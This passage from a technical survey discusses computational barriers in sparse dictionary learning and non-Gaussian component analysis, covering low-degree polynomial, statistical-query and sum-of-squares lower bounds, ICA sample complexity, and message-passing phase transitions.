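| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

At d = 100,000, the best polynomial of degree up to 8 separates the two means by only about 0.1 null standard deviations. At d = 1,000, the terms are large. A large advantage does not prove that a test works, because the polynomial might also vary a lot under the planted distribution, but the spectral method does work in this range.

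If the variance of x were not 1, c₂ would be nonzero and the sum would include the term Nc₂²/d. This is large once N ≫ d, so there would be no comparable gap. The gap arises because the covariance is uninformative, and the first informative moment, the fourth, has a factor of 1/d² instead of 1/d.

The formula also suggests why exhaustive search can do better. For small k, the average of τᵏ reflects typical pairs of directions. When k is comparable to d, the average mainly reflects rare pairs that nearly coincide. An exhaustive search tries so many directions that some nearly coincide with u, and low-degree polynomials do nothing equivalent.

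### The lower bound and the gap

Mao and Wein's theorem makes this calculation rigorous for Bernoulli–Gaussian vectors in the range d ≤ N. For any constant C₁ there is a constant C₂ such that, if

dρ ≥ √N · (log N)^C₂,

then the advantage is at most 2 for every degree up to (log N)^C₁. No such polynomial can then strongly separate the planted distribution from the null. Their proof bounds the term of degree k by 2(k¹²N/(ρ²d²))^(k/4), and with a somewhat larger C₂ the sum of these bounds tends to zero, which rules out weak separation as well.

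The theorem also limits spectral methods that use symmetric matrices of polynomial size whose entries are polynomials of constant degree. These include matrices larger than Mao and Wein's d × d matrix and matrices with entries of higher degree. Mao and Wein proved that when dρ ≫ √N, the norm of such a matrix cannot both stay below a threshold on null data with probability at least 1 − N^(−C), for a suitable constant C, and exceed that threshold by a constant factor on most planted data. The requirement of such a small error probability is a technical limitation, but their own spectral test satisfies it when dρ ≪ √N.

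An earlier low-degree bound covered only the case where d is of order N. Another, by d'Orsi and colleagues, covered a particular planted vector under similar conditions, but only for polynomials in which no variable has a power above 1. This excludes the traces that imitate spectral methods, which contain higher powers.

For N = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, the barrier lies near d = √N/ρ = 10,000, ignoring logarithms. The search for dependent samples can detect the planted vector for d up to nearly 900,000. With d fixed at 10,000, that search needs a little over 11,000 samples, while low-degree polynomials need about ρ²d² = 1,000,000.

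| Number of samples, for d = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1 | What is known, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| From about 10⁴ to 10⁶ | Exhaustive search succeeds; polynomials of degree up to a power of log N fail |
| Above about 10⁶ | The spectral method succeeds |

The ratio between the two sample sizes is about ρ²d, so the gap closes as ρ falls to 1/√d, which is 0.01 in this example. For sparser vectors, looking for the longest rows of the data matrix is enough.

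The figure of 10,000 is only a rough guide, because a single factor of log N, about 14 here, would raise it to 140,000. The factor k¹² also makes the proof's bound useless at this size. Even for degree 4, it would require dρ to be more than 4,000 times √N, which is impossible when d ≤ N = 1,000,000. The theorem describes what happens as N grows, so for a particular N one has to evaluate the exact formula, as in the table of terms above.

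### From detection to estimation

The lower bound applies to detecting whether a sparse vector v is present, whereas dictionary learning requires finding it. Mao and Wein connected the two problems by showing that any good estimator of v can be used to test whether v is present.

The test computes the ratio ‖v̂‖₁/‖v̂‖₂, where v̂ is the estimator's output, a vector in the observed subspace. For a Gaussian vector, this ratio is about 0.8√N. If N is at least a large enough constant times d, the ratio is close to this value for every vector in a purely random subspace, so on null data the test gives the same result whatever the estimator returns. For a Bernoulli–Gaussian v, the ratio is smaller by a factor of √ρ, and an accurate estimate of v has nearly the same ratio as v. With N = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, the ratios are about 798 for a Gaussian vector and 252 for v. The test outputs "planted"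 if the ratio is far from 798.

If the estimator comes within a small constant distance of v with probability at least 1 − δ, the test's two error probabilities sum to at most δ plus a term that vanishes faster than any power of 1/N. The ratio takes almost no time to compute, so if no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the planted vector, none can reliably estimate it either. The argument works only if ρ stays below 1 by a constant.

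Although detection can be easier than estimation in general, the two thresholds agree up to logarithmic factors for this problem when d ≪ N, because the spectral method estimates v in almost all of the parameter range where low-degree polynomials could detect it.

Low-degree polynomials provably fail at detection, which leads Mao and Wein to conjecture that all polynomial-time algorithms do. The reduction needs this unproved conjecture to imply that estimation is hard. Mao and Wein did not prove that low-degree polynomials fail to estimate v. *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020) developed tools for studying estimation directly, by bounding the smallest mean squared error that a degree-D polynomial can achieve, but they did not try this approach.

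### From polynomials to all algorithms

Like other low-degree bounds, Mao and Wein's theorem needs no unproved assumption, and it covers even polynomials whose coefficients would be hard to compute. But it does not prove that every polynomial-time algorithm fails when dρ ≫ √N.

A small advantage does not rule out every polynomial test, because the advantage depends on means and variances, and a polynomial could distinguish two distributions in some other way. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, point out that a discrete distribution can match all the low-degree moments of a Gaussian. Every low-degree polynomial then has the same mean under both, but the exact values distinguish them immediately. Kunisky and colleagues had proved the partial result that a small advantage rules out polynomials that are large on average under the planted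 distribution and exceed a lower threshold under the null with probability only exponentially small in D. Mao and Wein's result on spectral methods relies on this connection.

Adding noise removes the discrete counterexample, and Hsieh and colleagues proved that in some noisy models a small advantage does rule out every test based on certain polynomials. For random symmetric matrices, their theorem covers statistics that count weighted copies of a small fixed graph. Ruling out spectral methods in the same way would require extending the theorem to graphs with about log n vertices, which remains open. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) treats the failure of all tests that threshold a low-degree polynomial as stronger evidence of hardness than a bounded advantage.

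It is risky to infer from a lower bound for low-degree polynomials that all efficient algorithms fail. An earlier version of Mao and Wein's paper proved the same lower bound for Bernoulli–Rademacher vectors. That theorem is still correct, but lattice algorithms can recover those vectors with only d + 1 samples. Mao and Wein then restated their lower bound for Bernoulli–Gaussian vectors, where the lattice method fails because the nonzero entries are continuously distributed. They still expect dρ ≪ √N to be the true limit for polynomial-time algorithms when the entries of v are sufficiently noisy.

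The threshold is also unknown when d > N. A subspace of ℝᴺ cannot have dimension greater than N, but NGCA still makes sense with fewer samples than dimensions. Mao and Wein's algorithm requires d ≪ N, and they report that their upper and lower bounds do not match when d > N.

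## 2017 to 2025: hidden non-Gaussian directions and matching moments

Low-degree polynomials need about ρ²d² samples to detect a planted Bernoulli–Gaussian vector because its first three moments match those of a Gaussian. A distribution that matches more moments should be harder to detect. Between 2017 and 2025, theorists proved this for several families of algorithms, but not every theorem applies to sparse coefficients.

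### The gap for k − 1 matched moments

In the general version of non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA), each sample's component along the hidden direction u has a known distribution A, which need not be sparse. The first k − 1 moments of A equal those of a standard Gaussian (0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 15 and so on), but the k-th moment differs.

Write a sample as y = xu + g, where g is the Gaussian part. The average of a product of j entries of y depends only on the first j moments of x, so for j < k it is the same as for pure Gaussian data. The averages of all products of k entries form a d × d × … × d array, the k-th moment tensor. It differs from the Gaussian tensor by

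(E[xᵏ] − E[zᵏ]) · u⊗u⊗…⊗u,

which determines u, up to sign if k is even.

With finite data, we can only estimate this tensor. For even k, its entries fit into a square matrix with d^(k/2) rows. The difference above becomes a rank-one matrix whose norm does not depend on d, while the sampling errors behave roughly like a random matrix of norm √(d^(k/2)/N). The signal therefore exceeds the sampling errors when N ≫ d^(k/2). Dudeja and Hsu (2022), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, gave a spectral method that works at this sample size. Mao and Wein analysed this method for k = 4.

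With unlimited computation, one could instead project the data onto each direction in a fine grid and compare the result with A. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, but the chance of a false match in any one of them falls exponentially with N, so about d samples are enough. For d = 1,000, that is on the order of 1,000 samples for any fixed k, while the spectral method needs about a million for k = 4 and a billion for k = 6.

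In general, no method can succeed with far fewer than d samples. Let χ² be the average of (A(z)/G(z) − 1)² over a standard Gaussian z, where A(z) and G(z) are the densities of A and G. A lemma in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) implies that if A has mean zero and χ² = 1, the two error probabilities of any test based on d/8 samples add up to at least about 0.2.

### Statistical queries

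An SQ algorithm submits a function φ with values between 0 and 1 and receives an approximate value of its average over the data distribution. If the true average is p, the oracle called VSTAT(N) may return any number within

max(1/N, √(p(1−p)/N))

of p. This is roughly the error from averaging φ over N samples. For p = 1/2 and N = 10,000, it is 0.005. An algorithm must work even if every error is as unhelpful as possible within this range.

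Spectral methods, moment methods and many forms of local search fit the statistical query (SQ) model. Exhaustive search also fits, using at least one query for each direction in the grid. An SQ lower bound therefore limits the number of queries needed at a given accuracy, but not the time needed to compute the query function φ.

In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) proved the first general SQ lower bound for hidden directions. Suppose the oracle answers every query with its average under pure Gaussian data. This answer is valid unless the hidden direction changes the average by more than the tolerance, so a query can rule out only the directions that change its average this much. The proof shows that each query has few such directions.

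Let P_u be the distribution with hidden direction u, and let L_u be its density divided by the Gaussian density. The correlation between P_u and P_u′ is the average of (L_u − 1)(L_u′ − 1) over Gaussian data. In terms of the overlap τ between u and u′ and the Hermite averages c_j from the previous section, this correlation equals

Σ c_j² τʲ, summed over j ≥ k,

because c₁, …, c_{k−1} are zero. The sum of all the c_j² is χ², so the correlation is at most |τ|ᵏχ². For two random directions in 10,000 dimensions, τ is typically about 0.01, so τ⁴ is 10⁻⁸ and τ⁶ is 10⁻¹².

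Now suppose that q directions have pairwise correlations of at most γ, and that each raises the average of φ by at least t. Adding up the q changes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(qt)² ≤ qχ² + q²γ, so q ≤ χ²/(t² − γ) when t² > γ.

The same bound holds for directions that lower the average. A query with tolerance well above √γ can therefore rule out only a limited number of directions.

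For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, there are 2^Ω(d^c) directions whose pairwise inner products are at most about d^(c−1/2). When c is small, γ is close to d^(−k/2)χ². An SQ algorithm must then either make a number of queries exponential in a power of d or use queries with a tolerance of about d^(−k/4). Achieving that tolerance takes about d^(k/2) samples, as many as the spectral method needs.

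Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart applied this bound to mixtures of Gaussians. For every n, some distribution on the n roots of the n-th Hermite polynomial matches the first 2n − 1 Gaussian moments. Replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian, and rescaling to keep the variance at 1, preserves the match. In d dimensions, the data then form n thin parallel layers, often called pancakes. Finding the direction perpendicular to the layers takes d^Ω(n) samples or exponentially many queries.

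### SQ bounds for sparse coefficients

The argument requires χ² to be finite, which rules out sparse coefficients. A sparse coefficient is zero with probability 1 − ρ, while a Gaussian variable is zero with probability 0, so χ² is infinite. For Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with ρ ≤ 1/2, the nonzero values alone would also make χ² infinite, because their variance is at least 2, which makes their tails too heavy.

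*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) removed this condition. It proved directly that the average of any bounded query barely changes for most hidden directions, without using correlations between pairs of distributions. If A matches the first j moments for even j, an SQ algorithm needs either a tolerance of about d^(−j/4) or exponentially many queries.

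This theorem is strong when many moments match but weak for typical sparse coefficients. If exactly three moments match, the largest even j is 2, and the required tolerance is d^(−1/2). Reaching that tolerance takes about d samples, so the theorem gives no gap. If five moments match, j = 4 and the bound is about d² samples, while the spectral method needs about d³.

Ding and Hua's bound is sharper for Bernoulli–Rademacher coefficients, whose nonzero values are ±1/√ρ. It uses the statistical dimension, which for a sample size N is the largest q for which the average absolute correlation is at most 1/N on every set of pairs (u, u′) that has probability at least 1/q². An algorithm that succeeds with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ)q queries to VSTAT(N/3).

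Ding and Hua proved that for N between ρ²d^1.99 and ρ²d² divided by a power of log d, the statistical dimension is at least

exp((ρ²d²/(N · polylog d))^0.1).

For N = ρ²d^1.99 and ρ ≥ d^(−0.499), the theorem gives a lower bound of about exp(d^0.001) queries. This bound grows faster than any power of d but is still below 3 when d is a million, so the theorem is informative only in the limit of large d.

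The likelihood ratio does not exist for noiseless data, so Ding and Hua added a tiny amount of Gaussian noise and let it tend to zero. They derived the SQ bound from a low-degree bound, using a theorem by Brennan and colleagues that makes the two kinds of bound nearly interchangeable under certain conditions. Lattice algorithms beat this bound too, so they lie outside both the SQ and low-degree models.

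### Sum of squares as a search for the direction

Convex relaxations need separate lower bounds. In the sum-of-squares approach to NGCA, the unknown is a vector v = (v₁, …, v_d) that represents the hidden direction. It must satisfy two kinds of constraint:

- v_i² = 1/d for every i, which simplifies the calculations by allowing only directions with entries ±1/√d.
- For each small j, the average of the j-th Hermite polynomial of y·v over the samples y must be within about 1/√N of its average under A.

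Finding v itself may be infeasible, so the program of degree D searches for a pseudo-distribution over v, which assigns a number Ẽ[p] to every polynomial p(v) of degree at most D. The assignment must follow the same rules as in the algorithm of Barak and colleagues and satisfy the two constraints on average. If no such assignment exists, that proves the data contain no direction with distribution A.

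To prove a lower bound, one starts with pure Gaussian data, which contain no planted direction, and shows that a valid assignment still exists. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, did this for distributions that match k − 1 moments and satisfy two milder conditions. With fewer than d^((1−ε)k/2) samples, programs of degree much smaller than √(ε log d / log log d) fail to distinguish pure Gaussian data from data with a planted direction. A program of degree D has about dᴰ unknowns, so the theorem rules out all constant-degree programs and some that take longer than polynomial time.

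To construct the assignment, they used pseudo-calibration, a technique that Barak and colleagues introduced in 2016. Let Q be the distribution of pure Gaussian data Y, and let P be the planted distribution, in which Y really has a hidden direction v. Pseudo-calibration requires that

E_Q[f(Y) · Ẽ[p]] = E_P[f(Y) · p(v)]

for every low-degree polynomial f in the data. Low-degree polynomials therefore cannot distinguish the fictitious solution from a real one. If Ẽ[p] must itself be a low-degree polynomial in Y, the equation determines it completely. The coefficient of each normalised Hermite polynomial in Ẽ[p] is the average of that polynomial times p(v) under P.

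Take p = v₁v₂ and k = 4 as an example. The constant term is zero, because v₁ and v₂ have independent random signs. Terms of degree 1, 2 and 3 vanish because those moments match. Apart from small corrections, the terms of degree 4 add up to a multiple of

Σ (‖y_i‖² − d) · y_{i1} · y_{i2}, summed over the samples.

Up to scaling, this is nearly the corresponding entry of the matrix whose leading eigenvector solves the problem when N ≫ d². So the same statistic appears in both the best spectral algorithm and the proof that sum of squares fails below its threshold.

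The proof must still show that Ẽ gives no square a negative value. Let M be the matrix with a row and a column for each monomial of low degree, where each entry is the value Ẽ assigns to the product of its two monomials. If M has no negative eigenvalues, then no square gets a negative value. As in earlier proofs of this kind, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues wrote M approximately as LQ′Lᵀ and showed that Q′ has only positive eigenvalues.

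In earlier proofs, the largest part of Q′ was a fixed matrix independent of the data, so it was enough to show that the rest was small. For NGCA, Q′ also contains a family of data-dependent matrices that are almost as large, so they cannot be treated as errors. The new proof shows how these matrices multiply and uses this structure to translate them into matrices with at most D + 1 rows. Positivity then follows from identities for products of Hermite polynomials.

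Ghosh and colleagues encountered similar matrices in 2020, in the case where x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. They could eliminate these matrices because x takes only two values, but their bound held only up to d^(3/2) samples instead of d².

The two extra conditions determine which sparse coefficients the 2024 theorem covers. The first limits how fast the Hermite averages of A can grow. The second requires that E[p(x)²] not be too small compared with E[p(z)²] for any nonzero polynomial p of low degree. A Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient with constant ρ satisfies both. A Bernoulli–Rademacher coefficient fails the second, because p(x) = x(x² − 1/ρ) is zero at all three values the coefficient can take, but it satisfies the condition once a constant amount of Gaussian noise is added. If ρ shrinks like a power of 1/d, the fourth moment grows too fast for the first condition, so the theorem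 does not reproduce the factor ρ² in the low-degree threshold.

### Polynomial thresholds and limited memory

A polynomial threshold test outputs "planted" if a low-degree polynomial of the data exceeds a threshold. The low-degree bounds in the previous section do not rule out all such tests.

*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) proved the first substantial lower bound for this class of tests. Suppose that A matches the first j moments for an even number j, and that N < d^((1/4−c)j) for some constant c > 0. Then, for every polynomial of degree below a certain small power of d, the probabilities of answering "planted" under the two distributions differ by at most 0.11. The proof adapts methods from work on pseudorandom generators, which produce artificial data that such tests cannot distinguish from Gaussian data.

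The exponent is about j/4, compared with about j/2 in the SQ and low-degree bounds. A better proof could not raise it to j/2 in general, because Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues found a threshold test of degree about log d that needs only about d^(j/4) samples for some distributions with j matched moments. Threshold tests can therefore be more powerful than the low-degree tests of the previous section.

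For a Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient, j = 2, so the theorem applies only below about √d samples. Even with five matched moments, j = 4 and the bound stays below d samples, where exhaustive search is not guaranteed to work either, so a gap would require at least six matched moments. The theorem therefore does not settle whether some polynomial threshold test could find a typical sparse coefficient with far fewer than d² samples.

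Dudeja and Hsu instead proved a bound for algorithms that make T passes through the data and keep s bits of memory, with no limit on the computation at each step. For even k and a sufficiently weak signal of strength λ, such an algorithm fails if Nλ² · T · s is much smaller than d^(k/2+1). With about d bits of memory, k = 4 and Nλ² = d^(3/2), the algorithm needs at least about √d passes. Methods with little memory therefore need more passes when the sample is smaller, but the bound does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms.

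### Which sparse coefficients match more moments

To apply these bounds to a sparse coefficient, we have to find the first moment that differs from a Gaussian's. Scale the coefficient to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its nonzero values then have a mean square of 1/ρ. If κ is their kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, then

E[x⁴] = ρ · κ · (1/ρ)² = κ/ρ.

For Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, κ = 3, so k = 4 for every ρ < 1 and the barrier is quadratic in d.

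For Bernoulli–Rademacher coefficients, κ = 1, so the fourth moment is 1/ρ. At ρ = 1/3 it equals the Gaussian value of 3, and the fifth moment also matches by symmetry. The sixth moment is 1/ρ² = 9, while the Gaussian value is 15, so k = 6 and the barrier moves to d³. This is the three-point distribution from the Hermite construction, with values 0, √3 and −√3. Mao and Wein credit Dudeja and Hsu with a low-degree lower bound that matches their degree-six algorithm at ρ = 1/3.

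The exception is narrow. At ρ = 0.32, the fourth moment is 3.125, which exceeds the Gaussian value of 3 by 0.125. The signal for a fourth-moment method is proportional to this excess, and the number of samples needed grows with its inverse square. The method therefore needs about 64 times as many samples as it would for an excess of 1, which is still far fewer than d³ for large d.

For constant ρ, the next table gives the sample size below which each family provably fails, ignoring logarithms and small losses in the exponents. The SQ column comes from the three SQ theorems above.

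| Coefficient | k | Low-degree | SQ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli–Gaussian, ρ < 1 | 4 | d² | d, so no gap | d² |
| Bernoulli–Rademacher, ρ ≠ 1/3 | 4 | d² | d² | Not covered |
| Bernoulli–Rademacher, ρ = 1/3 | 6 | d³ | d² | Not covered |
| The same with constant Gaussian noise | 6 | d³ | d³ | d³ |

The last row is a mixture of three parallel pancakes. The noise makes χ² finite, so the 2016 SQ theorem applies. The noise also makes the known lattice algorithms fail.

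Other sparse distributions can match the fourth moment if their nonzero values have kurtosis below 3. Values spread uniformly over an interval around zero have κ = 1.8 and match at ρ = 0.6. But κ is never below 1, so the fourth moment is at least 1/ρ. This is above 3 when ρ < 1/3, so k is at most 4 there. At ρ = 1/3, only the Bernoulli–Rademacher distribution matches, because κ = 1 requires all nonzero values to have the same magnitude.

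Matching more moments requires denser coefficients. Suppose that x is drawn from a distribution A that matches the first 2j moments of a standard Gaussian z, and let p be a polynomial of degree j with p(0) = 1. The probability that x = 0 is at most E[p(x)²], which equals E[p(z)²]. For j = 2, the best choice is p(x) = 1 − x²/3, which gives an upper bound of 2/3. For j = 4, the bound is 8/15, so a coefficient that matches eight moments must be nonzero at least 7/15 of the time, or about 47%. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues showed in 2024 that for any number of moments, some matching distribution takes the value zero with positive probability, but this probability must shrink towards zero as the number of moments grows.

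Any hardness for a coefficient that is nonzero in, say, 1% of samples therefore cannot come from matching many moments. If the coefficient's distribution is symmetric, k = 4, and the predicted threshold is about ρ²d² as long as ρ is well above 1/√d. If its third moment is nonzero, k = 3, and the threshold falls to about d^(3/2) for constant ρ.

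## 2013 to 2025: from one hidden vector to a whole dictionary

The lower bounds in the last two sections concern a single sparse coefficient among Gaussian ones. In a sparse dictionary every coefficient is sparse, so these bounds are relevant to dictionary learning only if an argument connects the two problems.

### Which way a reduction has to run

Spielman and colleagues recovered complete dictionaries by finding sparse vectors in the row space of the data. Mao and Wein cite several later dictionary learning algorithms that use planted-vector search as a subroutine, so a better algorithm for planted vectors could lead to a better one for dictionaries. But a hard subroutine, whether planted-vector search or sparse coding, does not by itself make dictionary learning hard.

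To prove hardness, one has to turn planted data into dictionary data, so that a dictionary learner would find the planted vector. According to *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (Lou, Bresler and Pananjady, 2025), this takes a fast randomised procedure that converts data from the source problem, which we believe to be hard, into data that closely follow the target problem's distribution and have the same hidden answer. The procedure must do this without access to that answer.

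Sometimes the planted problem needs no conversion because it is already a special case of the problem the learner is guaranteed to solve. Planted data have the form y = xu + g, where x is sparse and g is Gaussian and perpendicular to u.

| Data the learner must handle | Is the planted problem a special case? |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal dictionary, any mix of sparse and Gaussian coefficients, find the atoms with sparse ones | Yes, u is the only such atom |
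| Atoms plus Gaussian noise of unknown covariance | Yes, u is the only atom and g is the noise |
| Atoms plus Gaussian noise of equal variance in all directions | No, g has no component along u |
| Orthogonal dictionary, at most one Gaussian coefficient | No, when d is above 2 |
| Every coefficient sparse | No |

With a single atom u and equal noise in all directions, the variance would be larger along u than elsewhere, so principal component analysis would find u from about d samples.

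The last row is the standard model of sparse dictionary learning. A reduction to it would have to replace the d − 1 Gaussian coefficients with sparse ones without knowing which directions are perpendicular to u. Nobody appears to have published such a reduction.

Another possible source of hardness is the planted clique problem. Theorists have reduced it, or variants that reveal partial information about the clique's location, to many statistical problems. One is a mixture of sparse regressions, where each response is z·v or −z·v, plus noise. Here z is a known random vector and v is an unknown d-dimensional vector with s nonzeros. For a signal of constant strength, about s log d samples are enough if computation time is unlimited, but the reduction suggests that efficient algorithms need about s² samples.

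Lou and colleagues extended this barrier to sparse phase retrieval, where the response is (z·v)² plus noise. Their reduction must turn a Gaussian observation with unknown mean θ into one with mean f(θ). Their procedure does this with error below δ, using a noise variance that grows only like a power of log(1/δ). Applying f directly to the observation gives the wrong distribution, and adding enough noise to hide the discrepancy to the same accuracy would require a variance that grows like a power of 1/δ.

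Their other main examples are tensor principal component analysis and finding a planted submatrix. Dictionary learning and planted sparse vectors are not among them, and it seems to be an open question whether the hardness of planted clique extends to either.

### When all the coefficients are non-Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the model y = Ax, where A is a d × d matrix and the entries of x are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian. Dictionary learning with a complete dictionary and independent sparse coefficients is a special case. In *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Auddy and Yuan (2023) studied how many samples ICA needs as d grows.

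They scale the coefficients to have variance 1, and assume that slightly more than eight moments are finite and that the excess kurtosis, E[x⁴] − 3, is bounded away from zero and infinity. For Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients the excess kurtosis is 3/ρ − 3, so ρ must be bounded away from 0 and 1. They also assume A is orthogonal, which can be arranged by rescaling the data if their covariance is known. The error ε is the sine of the angle between an atom and its estimate, for the worst-estimated atom.

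No method can achieve an error below about √(d/N) for every such distribution, so N must be at least of order d/ε². Auddy and Yuan proved that this many samples are also enough. Their method estimates the average fourth power of the data along up to 9ᵈ directions, limiting the influence of extreme values. It then looks for the set of d orthogonal atoms that best fits these estimates. The method is far too slow to use unless d is tiny.

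A more common approach is to maximise the kurtosis of the data over all directions. For a unit vector w, the excess kurtosis of w·y is

Σ κ_j (a_j·w)⁴,

where κ_j is the excess kurtosis of the j-th coefficient. If all κ_j are positive, the local maxima are exactly the atoms and their negatives. With finite data, however, one can only maximise the sample average of (w·y)⁴, and Auddy and Yuan proved that this fails when N is below a constant times d². The maximiser is then nearly perpendicular to every atom.

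Maximising the sample fourth moment can select directions that fit individual samples instead of the true atoms. Let w be the unit vector along the first sample y₁, whose length is about √d. This sample alone contributes ‖y₁‖⁴/N, or about d²/N, to the average. For d = 1,000, N = 100,000 and Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with ρ = 0.5, the first sample contributes about 10 and the others together contribute about 3, so the sample average along y₁ is about 13. The true fourth moment along an atom is 6.

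Above d² samples, Auddy and Yuan gave a polynomial-time method. It builds on FastICA, a standard algorithm that starts from a random direction and repeatedly updates it to increase the kurtosis. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the atoms, and it would take exponentially many restarts to find a good one. Their method instead computes a starting point from the fourth-order tensor Σ κ_j a_j⊗a_j⊗a_j⊗a_j:

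1. Estimate the tensor from the data.
2. Combine its d × d slices with random Gaussian weights. Apart from estimation error, the result is a matrix Σ κ_j g_j a_j a_jᵀ, where the g_j are independent Gaussians.
3. Repeat this at least about d² times and keep the matrix with the largest leading singular value. One atom's weight is then likely to be well above the rest, so the leading singular vector is close to that atom.

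Without the random weights, an eigenvector computation could not distinguish the atoms when all the κ_j are equal. In the first step, the usual sample average would require about d³ samples, largely because it implicitly estimates the covariance, which is already known to be the identity. Using the known covariance and projecting away some of the remaining noise reduces this to d².

From this starting point, about log d FastICA updates reduce the error to √(d/N). The method then removes the component along that atom from the data and looks for the next one. In total it needs about max(d², d/ε²) samples, which exceeds the statistical limit of about d/ε² only when the target error ε is above 1/√d. For d = 1,000, that threshold is about 0.03. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the statistical limit is 100,000 samples and the method needs a million.

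### Do efficient methods need d² samples for ICA?

Auddy and Yuan also state a matching lower bound for low-degree polynomials. For some constant c, every estimator that is a polynomial of degree at most c log d has an error above some constant when N is below about d²/(log d)¹⁰. If we ignore constants, the logarithmic factor keeps this threshold below d until d is above 3 × 10¹⁵. The argument uses the probability densities of the coefficients, so it does not cover coefficients that are exactly zero with positive probability.

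The outline of the proof has a more basic problem. It reduces estimation to testing whether A equals P or Q, two fixed orthogonal matrices, and relies on a lemma that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the two cases. But suppose Q is the same as P except that the first two atoms are rotated by 45° in their common plane, and all coefficients have excess kurtosis κ. Along the first atom of P, the data have excess kurtosis κ if A = P, but only κ/2 if A = Q. Averaging the fourth powers of the data along that atom is therefore a degree-four test, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on d. If the coefficients all have the same distribution, then for every Q as far from P as the outline requires, some atom of P gives such a test.

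The outline therefore does not establish the bound. A valid proof would have to keep A random and withhold it from the test, as Mao and Wein do with the hidden direction u. The limit on sample kurtosis and the guarantee for the efficient method do not depend on this step. A threshold near d² samples is still a reasonable guess for ICA, because low-degree polynomials provably need about that many to detect one Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient with fixed ρ among Gaussian ones.

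### What noise costs any method

ICA assumes a complete dictionary and no noise. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, derived limits for noisy data and any m ≥ d. They measure the total squared error, summed over all atoms. If the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so that it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, the worst-case total error of any method is at least of order

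m²/(SNR · N),

where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is the average of ‖Ax‖² divided by the average of ‖e‖².

Jung and colleagues conclude that N must grow like m² for the total error to vanish. The d² threshold for ICA is similar, but it applies even to a rough estimate of each atom. Dividing the total error by m gives an average squared error of m/(SNR · N) per atom, so a typical error of ε per atom requires about m/(SNR · ε²) samples. This has the same form as the statistical limit d/ε² for ICA.

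The proof constructs 2^(m(d−1)/5) dictionaries that are close together but far enough apart that an accurate estimator can identify which one generated the data. Each noisy sample carries limited information about which dictionary was used, so an accurate estimator needs many samples. To make this information easy to calculate, Jung and colleagues give the estimator the codes X as well as the data. The bound therefore reflects only the samples needed to average out the noise when the codes are known, and it disappears as the noise goes to zero.

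They derived a second bound by revealing only which coefficients are nonzero and assuming that the nonzero values are Gaussian. It is of order m²/(SNR² · N · d), which is larger than the first bound only when SNR is well below 1/d.

Every atom must also appear in at least one sample, which requires about (m/s) log m samples even without noise. For m = 10,000 and s = 50, this is about 1,800 samples. The first noise bound, with the constants from the proof, is only about 600 samples for SNR = 1 and ε = 0.1.

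Jung and colleagues showed that the first bound is tight in the special case where the true dictionary is known to be close to the identity matrix and the nonzero coefficients are ±1. If the noise in each entry is small enough, rounding the entries of y to −1, 0 or 1 gives the code, and averaging the samples with these codes as weights gives the atoms. This method is very fast only because it starts with an approximate dictionary. In ICA, the computational difficulty is finding such a starting point.

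### A hard phase predicted by physicists

Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2014), in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*, tried to calculate exactly both the statistical limit and the limit of an efficient algorithm. They had presented part of the work in 2013. In their model, d, m and N grow together in fixed proportions, the entries of A are Gaussian, the codes are Bernoulli–Gaussian with a fixed ρ, and the algorithm knows these distributions.

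Their statistical limit matches a count of equations and unknowns. Noiseless data give dN equations, while A has dm entries and the codes have about ρmN nonzero values. There are more equations than unknowns when

N > dm/(d − ρm).

Kabashima and colleagues predicted that, for m = 2d and ρ = 0.2, unlimited computation could recover the dictionary once there are more than about 1.67m samples.

Their efficient algorithm is a version of approximate message passing, which alternately improves its estimates of A and X. It starts with almost no information about either. According to their equations, each round multiplies this small amount of information by

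(Nd/m²) · (ρ/(ρ + Δ))²,

where Δ is the variance of the noise in each entry. Without noise, the estimates improve only if N > m²/d, which is 2m in the example. Between 1.67m and 2m samples, and possibly somewhat above 2m, the true dictionary is the best explanation of the data, but the algorithm makes no progress towards it. This is the predicted hard phase.

When ρ is very small and m = 2d, the predicted minimum number of samples is m with unlimited computation and 2m with message passing. The number needed for message passing grows without bound as ρ approaches 0.317, because above that density the algorithm cannot find the codes even when given the dictionary. Noise can remove the gap. In the example with ρ = 0.2, a noise variance of 0.01, or 5% of the signal variance, is enough to make the two predicted errors equal for every N.

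These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the low-degree bounds. The thresholds are all proportional to m, so when m is proportional to d, message passing would need only about d samples. Low-degree polynomials can approximate a constant number of rounds of message passing, yet they need about d² samples to detect a single sparse direction among Gaussian ones. The results do not formally contradict each other, because the models differ and message passing may need more rounds as d grows.

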